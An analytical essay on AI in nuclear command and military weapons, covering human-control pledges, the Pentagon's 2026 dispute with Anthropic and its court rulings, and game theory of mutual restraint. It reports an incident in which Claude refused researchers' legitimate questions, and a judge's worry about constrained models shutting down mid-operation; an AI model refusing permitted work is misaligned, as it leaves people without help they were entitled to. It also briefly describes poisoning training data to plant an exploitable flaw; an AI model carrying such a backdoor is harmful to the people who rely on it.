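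The newest pledge would keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and deny AI autonomy in "major military actions". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It would cover much more than nuclear weapons, though nobody has said what counts as major. The two governments did not put the pledge in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

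### What AI is supposed to add

In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said he wanted AI mainly for planning and for keeping track of information. He said it would help his command use terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor". Cotton would have to promise an answer in a couple of hours if a president asked for something new, and he much preferred to offer options in a couple of minutes. He gave the modest examples of sorting surveillance reports and knowing the status of his own forces. TWZ reported that he also said his headquarters would never have a computer like the one that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

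These savings are plausible because much of the work is still manual, so even fairly simple software could save time. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes operations centres where staff officers type in information by hand or read it out over secure telephones, and reports that American nuclear command used floppy disks until 2019.

Leaders would have at most half an hour of warning, so saving even a few minutes could matter. In a hypothetical case where officers needed 12 minutes to work out what the sensors had detected, software that cut this to six would give the president six more minutes to think. France, Britain and the United States said in 2022 that they have procedures to give leaders "sufficient time", and faster analysis could help them provide it.

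But the president may not get the extra minutes. A government might use them to strike sooner, or its rivals might speed up as well, until people had to rely on AI to keep up. Shanahan reports that many scholars who worry about nuclear AI also see ways it could be stabilising, through better early warning, more consistent tracking, safer warheads and new tools for checking that states are disarming. He thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in a launch, would probably outweigh the benefits. Scharre and Depp also see both opportunities and risks, and call China's 2024 pledge a "valuable first step" with much work still to do.

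### The dispute over warning data

In January 2025, CSIS held a debate on the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in nuclear command. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, spoke for the motion, and Paul Scharre, who had led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, spoke against it. Neither wanted a machine to decide whether to launch, so they argued mostly about whether AI should process the information that reaches the president.

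Mineiro's first argument was that AI is already in use in chip design, image and signal processing, and the analysis of missile warnings. Eight months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. They were probably counting different things as AI, since Mineiro's broad definition includes a lot of older software. Long use of that software is a weak reason to trust a neural network, a form of machine learning whose reasoning even its developers often cannot explain.

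Her stronger argument was that computers are good at finding patterns in huge quantities of data, so if they classified the incoming objects and worked out their flight paths, people could spend their time considering the consequences of a response.

Scharre replied by citing a 2003 accident in which the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while its operators were nominally in control. He thought the operators did not understand the system well enough to control it, and that a president advised by AI could be in the same position. Experiments on automation bias can test how often people defer to machines in this way. Scharre also feared that a warning program might work well through years of peace, so that officers came to trust it, and then fail in the first real crisis. But if leaders did not trust the program, its warnings would only add to the confusion.

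People also have a poor record of handling nuclear weapons. Scharre himself gave the example of 2007, when the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University suggested that an automatic alert might have helped. Scharre agreed about simple checks like this, but not about complex systems. He said self-driving cars had improved through accidents on real roads, and that learning this way would be unacceptable in nuclear command.

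Part of Scharre's case is out of date. His flat claim that AI can't adapt to new situations was too strong even in early 2025, and Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks. But the comparison with cars still holds, because even a more capable program would be untested when its first nuclear crisis came. Mineiro's case also has a weak point. She said that accountability always returns to the person who decides. But when Heather Williams, the moderator, asked whether one could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a faulty picture of events, Mineiro replied, "No. You would not." So although the president would be accountable for the order, perhaps nobody could be held responsible for the misreading that prompted it.

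### Sorting tasks by what an error would do

Scharre suggested that agencies ask, for each use of AI, what would happen if the system failed and how far the damage could go before a person had time to step in. Nuclear weapons must always be available to the president and must never be used by accident or without authority, so a nuclear command system can fail in two ways. It can lose an order, which weakens deterrence, or it can raise a false alarm that ends in a launch.

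Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force told a 2025 panel that AI could use past data to plan repairs and upgrades to communications systems. If it predicts badly, a part fails before it is replaced or a technician replaces one that still works, and people usually discover the mistake in peacetime. Shanahan also sees clear value and minimal risk in much of the work on warhead design and weapon safety. An error in a model of a warhead could go unnoticed for longer, but physicists would have years to look for it.

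In cyber defence, a program that misses an intruder leaves the network no worse off than before, unless staff have stopped watching for intruders themselves. A program allowed to block suspicious traffic is more dangerous because it might cut a healthy link during an attack. Scharre warned that an enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the program seemed to work normally until the enemy chose to exploit it.

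Major General Ty Neuman of the US Air Force wants AI to route orders along the fastest and most secure path, because no human operator could tell which of many signals an enemy had compromised. A bad choice of path would delay or lose the order, but sending it over several channels at once limits that damage. Using AI to decide whether an order is genuine is far more dangerous, because software that accepted a forgery could help launch a missile that no president had ordered. Congress included the validation of orders among the safeguards that AI should not compromise.

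Scharre called it sensible to let software identify a mobile missile launcher in a picture. An analyst can check the picture, and an agency can test the software on real launchers in peacetime. Even software that works may be dangerous, though. Shanahan warns that a state might have more reason to strike first if its launchers and submarines were no longer hidden.

Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack came once a century, and that an attack-warning program always detected it but also gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In 100 years the program would give about 37 false alarms and one true one, so each alarm would have less than a 3 per cent chance of being real.

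The usual protection against false alarms is a second sensor of a different kind. If it had the same error rate as the first and its errors were independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years, and a double alarm would be real about 96 per cent of the time. Most of that protection would disappear if one program interpreted both sensors, because a single flaw could then produce both alarms. An agency that wants to use AI for warning therefore has a strong reason to keep the two data streams separate and to interpret them with separate software.

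Scharre objected most to a program that would predict a surprise attack from indirect signs. He called it "a terrible application" because there are no data to learn from and the right answer depends on context. Tracking a missile already in flight is a better-defined problem, and is the kind of work Mineiro had in mind. Scharre remained wary of any software that feeds into the decision to fire and might behave differently in a crisis.

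**Option generation.** A president choosing from a list of options cannot easily see what it leaves out, and in a crisis may have no time to ask. Even Mineiro did not think AI would help to compose the response to an attack, and she said it could not replace rigorous planning. Cotton wanted options within minutes, but he seems to have meant that AI would get information to his planners faster. Shanahan considers large language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. He is even more wary of AI agents, which can act across networks with little supervision, and doubts they could ever be safe in nuclear command.

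All of them refuse to let AI decide to launch, but Mineiro's wording was loose. She excluded only automatic release with humans "not on the loop", which read literally would let a machine fire while a person watched and could stop it. Her insistence that the final judgement is human suggests she did not mean this, but a pledge that said "on the loop" instead of "in the loop" could allow what it was meant to ban.

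A larger weakness of the sorting is that information moves from one task to another. A wrong label on a photograph might be harmless in a conventional intelligence unit, but not if a summary based on it reached officers deciding whether an attack was coming. Shanahan worries most that leaders might not know AI had played any part.

### Fail-safe reviews

For this reason, many specialists think that keeping a person in the loop is not enough. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Isabelle Williams's September 2026 essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, proposes one way to go further.

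Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews with AI in mind. In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test it properly and that human judgement remained central. She thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. The commercial firms that build the most advanced models mostly do not understand nuclear operations, and many of the people who run nuclear forces do not understand the models.

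Shanahan describes some of this work. Analysts would map how AI in conventional sensors, networks and intelligence systems could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely ways to the most dangerous, and red teams would try to make the systems fail. This would be a huge job, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, not counting the conventional ones that feed into them.

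Such a review could show, for example, whether one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, or whether a language model wrote a summary on a general's desk. A government could conduct one without waiting for its rivals, but would have to repeat it whenever a supplier changed a model, since the old results might no longer apply. Outsiders would probably see little of the findings, so a review would protect the government from its own mistakes more than it would reassure other countries.

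No review can make up for the lack of experience with nuclear war, so reviewers might well conclude that nobody could show a particular warning program to be safe enough. Shanahan accepts that some uses may need to be banned outright. A government that followed such advice would keep AI out of that function, even though it had started by accepting AI as long as a person made the final decision.

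## The case that national protection requires military AI

A defence agency that keeps AI out of its weapons takes a risk with its citizens' lives. Citizens cannot buy their own missile defences or raise private armies, and they pay taxes and obey the law partly because the state promises to protect them. A defence minister who turns down an effective weapon puts the whole country at risk, whereas a pacifist who refuses to fight mainly risks his or her own life. If citizens would be less safe without military AI, the minister has a duty to use it.

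Two arguments for abstaining, consent and irreversibility, can also support this position. Most citizens never agreed to go undefended, just as bystanders abroad never agreed to the risk of a mistaken launch. And if an attack destroys a city that a better defence would have saved, that loss is as irreversible as an accidental war.

Some attacks also move faster than people can respond. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described a scenario in which the United States has only 90 seconds to answer a Chinese hypersonic missile, SecurityWeek reports. He said the country needs AI for projects like Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, because an operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. If 20 missiles arrived together, an operator handling them one at a time would have four and a half seconds for each. Requiring a person to approve every interceptor would probably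 let some missiles through.

This way of thinking now shapes American policy. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

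Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, is the best-known opponent of that order, but he accepts most of the argument behind it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) affirms the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and thinks even fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence.

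Amodei's company, Anthropic, also sells AI to the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have military contracts too. When executives of these companies tell a government that its safety depends on AI, they are recommending their own products. The claim could still be true, but it needs evidence beyond their word.

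### Defence, parity and superiority

Officials and executives often conflate the claims that a country needs AI to stop attacks, to match its rivals and to stay ahead of them, though each claim needs different evidence.

The claim about stopping attacks is the easiest to test. An agency could fire target missiles and decoys at the same shield with and without AI, and count how many missiles each version stopped. It would also have to count the friendly aircraft that each version wrongly identified as targets, as the Patriot system did in 2003. Reliably distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one takes nearly 400 shots with each version, which would be expensive, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations and recorded radar data.

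Evidence about cyber defence should arrive sooner, because engineers can count how many flaws found by AI they repair before an attacker exploits them. The American government evidently believes in this use. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, although the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk a month earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes news reports from the time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. These events show what officials thought they needed, but they don't establish how much the model improved security.

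An agency arguing that its country needs AI for parity would have to show that a rival has a particular capability, that the capability gives the rival an advantage, and that copying it is the best response. Intelligence agencies can sometimes show the first. The public usually cannot, because the Chinese and Russian promises of human control disclose almost nothing about what either country has installed. The third claim is often the weakest. If China used AI to find American submarines, for example, the United States would gain more from quieter submarines and better decoys than from finding Chinese submarines in return. Similarly, nets, guns and jamming might be a better first response to a large autonomous swarm than another swarm.

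The claim that national protection requires superiority in military AI needs the most evidence. Someone would have to show that a country could gain a lead, that the lead would last, and that rivals would not respond by arming faster or by attacking before the lead became decisive. A race for superiority also worsens what theorists call the security dilemma, in which states arm because others' defences frighten them. Amodei also supports a lead, since he wants export controls on advanced chips to secure a "democratic advantage". That might be desirable, but the duty to protect cannot require it of every government, because China's leaders have the same duty to their citizens as America's and the two countries cannot both be ahead.

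The strongest examples, such as the 90-second missile attack, involve stopping an attack. They give little support for using AI to plan nuclear strikes, and an automated retaliation system would have to be justified by its effect on deterrence instead.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over whether a company may limit how the military uses its AI. The dispute helps show what the Pentagon thinks its duty to protect the country entitles it to demand. It is poor evidence about whether AI in catastrophic weapons makes anyone safer, because the two sides were not arguing about nuclear command.

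American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

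Amodei argued that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democratic values, even where it was still legal. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for them, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Fortune (2026) reports. He also said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a radio station. If he meant this, the Pentagon was insisting on the right to use AI in ways it did not intend to.

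That has two possible explanations. "Human involvement" might include a weapon that a person merely switches on, in which case the two sides did disagree about weapons. Or the Pentagon might have been worried mostly about depending on a supplier. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and that they could lose access to its models.

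### The missile question

Michael tried to settle the argument with a hypothetical attack. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, writing that in early December Michael asked about hypersonic missiles heading for American soil and was outraged by Amodei's answer. Three days after that report, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a defence official's version, in which the conversation took place in January and the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official summarised Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out", as Futurism quoted it from the Washington Post.

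Michael later gave a version of this account in a court declaration, stating that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic disputes the implication and told NBC News that every version of its proposed contract language would have let its models support missile defence.

Officials very probably asked Anthropic about a missile attack, but the famous reply is a paraphrase by someone on the Pentagon's side. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond limiting how its AI could be used.

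The hypothetical shows that missile defence needs fast machines, but it does not justify giving the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, even if Amodei said exactly what the official claimed. Nobody could wait for a supplier's approval during a 90-second attack, which is a good objection to granting exceptions case by case, but the two sides could write missile defence into the contract in advance. It is also unclear why an interceptor would need a large language model like Claude, since systems like Patriot were highly automated long before such models existed.

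### From an ultimatum to the courts

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

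On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he made the designation formal a few days later.

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The memo is weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are worthless, because Amodei was describing a competitor that had just benefited from his company's exclusion. The deal shows that the Pentagon could replace a supplier that refused its terms.

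Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She also doubted that officials really feared the company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

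The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon 2–1 in the other case on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostility. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company made no further changes to the model. The majority also attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, whereas Lin had seen retaliation for speech.

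The majority relied partly on an incident at an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This seems to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also discusses. The researchers were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the national security version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the military's model would fail in battle. But the general worry is reasonable. Reuters reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A commander would want to know about that possibility whatever Hegseth's motives were.

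This worry can also be used to argue against military AI. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon's lawyers won with the premise that the model is unpredictable, which people who want AI kept out of weapons have used for years. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If such a model is too unpredictable to trust in an operation because it might refuse, it might also be too unpredictable to trust because it could act when it shouldn't.

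On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's ruling protects the company from the wider ban.

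### May a supplier refuse?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His argument has democratic force because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the armed forces could not do without a company's product, that company might end up deciding which wars they could fight.

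Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a company supplies the military with something vital and keeps control over its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what will work.

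How much this counts against Anthropic depends on what it was doing. If a company declines to sell a product, the government can buy another, and if the company sells with written limits, the government can reject them, as the Pentagon did. A company would have a real veto if it could turn its product off during a battle, but Anthropic had no such switch. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor and objected only to the punishment.

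A supplier's refusal also deserves more weight when it rests on technical knowledge of the product than when it rests on political judgement. A shell manufacturer can warn that its shells may explode in the barrel above a certain temperature without trying to run the war. Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons was a similar technical warning, and the Pentagon could check it, since it already tests each Claude model before use. His objection to domestic surveillance was a political judgement, on which he has no more authority than any other citizen. He may still decline to take part, as a doctor may decline to assist at an execution.

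A lawful use of military AI can still be unwise. Lawmakers have barely addressed some uses, and governments are still negotiating over autonomous weapons, so a contract for any lawful use permits almost anything not yet prohibited. In a democracy, the remedy is for legislators to write the missing rules, which would have more legitimacy than a company's terms of service and last longer than a spokesman's promise. Until they do, a supplier's conditions may be one of the few limits in place.

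A single company's refusal hardly leaves a country defenceless while its competitors are willing to sell, but a joint refusal could. Workers at OpenAI and Google moved in this direction when they published an open letter that supported Amodei and accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company", Fortune reported. A joint refusal might keep AI out of a weapon, but it would also let a few unelected people make defence policy for everyone. The government would have a much stronger case for compelling the companies to help with a missile shield than with an anti-personnel swarm.

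Anthropic also had commercial reasons to fight. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, and it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A reputation for principle may also help it with other customers. But it could have avoided the quarrel by signing the contract.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the appeals court's decision, the government could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is a litigant's description, but the ruling may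 also harm safety. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among the people best placed to understand catastrophic misuse. The Pentagon would want to hear about a dangerous flaw in nuclear warning software, but a supplier that expected punishment for raising doubts might not report it.

### Rivals and secrecy

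Rivals will probably build military AI even if a country refuses to, and this is the most common argument against refusing. But it doesn't follow that each use of AI would make the country safer.

Suppose an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of firing a missile at a city over the next ten years, and AI would raise the chance of stopping it from 50 to 60 per cent. AI would then cut the chance of losing the city from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. If the same software added more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an equally deadly accident, people would be less safe with it. A rival's AI might double the chance of an attack, which would double the benefit of the defensive software to 0.2 points, but the risk of that software causing an accident would not fall.

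Defence agencies would have to make this comparison for each use. The most likely serious accident with a missile shield is shooting down a friendly aircraft, which is terrible but far less so than losing a city. The case for using AI there looks strong, provided that it stops more missiles. An accident with software that recommends nuclear strikes could start a war that destroyed many cities, and it is harder to say which attack the software would prevent. The duty to protect citizens might therefore require AI in a missile shield and forbid it in nuclear strike planning, even if a rival used it for both.

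Outsiders can rarely make the comparison themselves because the figures are secret. They are secret for good reason, since an enemy who knew how many missiles a shield could stop could send more. But secrecy also makes weak claims hard to challenge, and the Anthropic case is a rare one in which a lawsuit exposed such a claim. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts that the company produced evidence that it had no access to the model once the military had installed it, and that the government then abandoned the claim.

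Courts will not often look so closely. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and even a mistaken judgement can be reasonable. Congress also learned little, because although the law required Hegseth to explain the risk to its committees, his letters described no milder measures he had considered.

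Secrecy is more worrying when the people who advise on what a country needs also sell it. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that will assess new technologies and recommend how the United States can keep its military advantage. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued the Pentagon, claiming that the panel violates a law on open meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that on 23 November a judge ordered that the panel's records be preserved but did not decide the case. The organisation running the project has said that taking part will not give anyone an advantage in winning contracts.

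The panel could be right that the country needs more military AI. To find out, the government could give the test results for each proposed use to independent experts who have security clearances and no financial stake in the decision. They could check whether a missile shield that uses AI stops more missiles than an ordinary one, while keeping the numbers secret from enemies.

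## The case for restraint only if rivals agree to it

Some people would keep AI out of catastrophic weapons only if rivals did the same, and think it would be reckless to do so alone. They share the abstainers' fear that AI could cause a nuclear war by mistake and the Pentagon's fear of falling behind. The United States and China would probably both be safer if neither let software recommend nuclear strikes. But if only the United States refused, an accident with Chinese software could still destroy it, and it might also be at a disadvantage in a crisis.

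Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues for mutual restraint. He wants the major nuclear powers to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He doesn't say that a country would be reckless to commit before its rivals do.

Governments come closer to saying that their restraint depends on their rivals' when they discuss nuclear disarmament in general, and each can support restraint in principle while it waits for others to act. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that disarmament needs a universal commitment and a framework that treats all countries alike. China said the states with the largest arsenals should make substantial cuts first, so that others could join later. Four days later, according to UN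 Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the United States told the same committee that China and Russia were the obstacle.

### Two games

Two simple games show when it makes sense for a country to wait for a rival to agree to restraint. In each, two countries decide whether to adopt AI in some function of a catastrophic weapon, without knowing each other's choice. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that country.

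| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both adopt | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one adopts | 4 for the adopter, 1 for the abstainer | 3 for the adopter, 1 for the abstainer |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by adopting AI whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, the country gets 4 points by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If the rival adopts, it gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. Both countries can work this out, so both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. A promise doesn't solve the problem, because a country that believed its rival's promise would still gain a point by breaking its own. Mutual restraint needs a penalty for cheating that is larger than that gain.

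The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to run after a hare. Here the best choice depends on what the rival will probably do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival abstains. Then the average payoffs are:

- abstaining: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- adopting: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Abstaining is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is more than one half. A government that is 70 per cent sure its rival will abstain expects a payoff of 3.1 from abstaining and 2.7 from adopting. If it is only 30 per cent sure, it expects 1.9 from abstaining and 2.3 from adopting, so it should adopt.

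A country is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather be the only one with AI than have nobody use it, and in a stag hunt if it would rather nobody used it. Being the only one brings a military advantage, but also a risk of accidents that the country shares with its rival, since a mistaken launch by either could destroy both. Which the country prefers depends on whether the advantage is larger than the accident risk.

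Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt probably varies from one use of AI to another. Software that finds a rival's submarines could give its owner a large advantage, and a malfunction would usually mean a wasted search, so it looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Software that recommends nuclear strikes is more like a stag hunt, because at best it gives a president better options a little sooner, while one bad recommendation could lead to the destruction of cities in both countries.

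Some uses fit neither game. Suppose Russia let a machine decide when to launch. An American copy would add a second source of accidents without removing the Russian one. The United States would do better to abstain whatever Russia did, without waiting for an agreement, unless the copy deterred some attack that American submarines don't already deter. But if software reliably reduced false alarms, each country would want its rival to have it too, and an agreement to abstain would make both less safe.

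### How much trust a government would need

The stag hunt becomes harder with more than one rival. Suppose a single adopter is enough to spoil mutual restraint, and each rival has an independent 80 per cent chance of abstaining. With three rivals, the chance that all abstain is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, which is barely enough to justify abstaining. A fourth rival lowers it to 41 per cent. If a government insisted on restraint by all eight other nuclear-armed states, each would have to be about 92 per cent likely to abstain.

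These are worst-case figures, because not all the countries are rivals of one another. Pakistan presumably worries more about India's software than Britain's. But the United States watches both Russia and China, China watches the United States and India, and India watches China and Pakistan, so an agreement between two of them could fail because of a third.

A country could make abstention less risky by developing the software without installing it, so that it could catch up quickly if a rival cheated. If this raised the lone abstainer's payoff in the stag hunt from 1 to 1.5, abstaining would be the better choice whenever the rival's chance of abstaining was above one third. But the rival may not be able to tell a laboratory project from a secret deployment, and could be frightened into adopting first.

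Su and colleagues describe that kind of fear. A state may put more automation into its own nuclear forces if it believes it is being left behind. It may do the same if it fears its sensors will miss a stealthy attack, even if its rival only wanted better sensors.

### Checking for software

An arms control agreement usually depends on each side being able to find out whether the other is cheating. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but they can't detect software, so a warning centre that uses machine learning looks the same from above as one that doesn't.

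Inspectors inside the building would not have a much easier job, because the hosts could install different software the day after an inspection. Rebuilding a destroyed missile takes months at least, but restoring a deleted program can take minutes. The hosts would also have good reason to keep inspectors out. To confirm that no AI interprets the warning data, an inspector would need to see how that data reaches the country's leaders, and could then tell an enemy how to block or fake it.

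Governments don't even agree on what an inspector would inspect. Su and colleagues find that in China the term for nuclear command and control mainly means software and applications, whereas the American term covers an infrastructure for warning, planning, decisions and orders. Both governments could promise to keep AI out of "nuclear command" and mean quite different things. The boundary of nuclear command is also shifting. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that AI is spreading through early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and says it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control."

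Slow detection matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries play it once a year for 20 years and agree to abstain, and each will adopt for good if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats from the start gains one point a year, scoring 4 instead of 3, until its rival finds out. After that it loses one point a year, scoring 2 instead of 3. It therefore gains overall if it keeps its cheating secret for more than ten years. It would be very hard to hide a new class of submarine for that long, but a program in a bunker might stay secret unless a spy or a defector revealed it.

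The political prospects for verification are not promising even for weapons that inspectors can count. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientists to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. Russia said it would vote against the proposal and not join the group, because it thinks verification methods should be worked out in negotiations on specific treaties. The United States said it shared the goal but voted against the group because of the cost. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball complains that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

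### Substitutes for inspection

Because full verification looks unlikely, most proposals try to make restraint more believable by other means.

**Declarations** are the easiest option, and most nuclear-armed states have already promised some form of human control. In a stag hunt, a declaration could help, because a government that expects its rival to abstain has no reason to break its own word. But a government that planned to adopt would make the same promise, because it would get 3 instead of 2 if its rival abstained. A rival learns more from a declaration that names particular functions, or one that would embarrass the government at home if broken.

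Su and colleagues suggest returning to the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States left out of its 2023 declaration on military AI. The United States dropped it because officials from countries without nuclear weapons had questioned it. In private, some of them worried that a promise of human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

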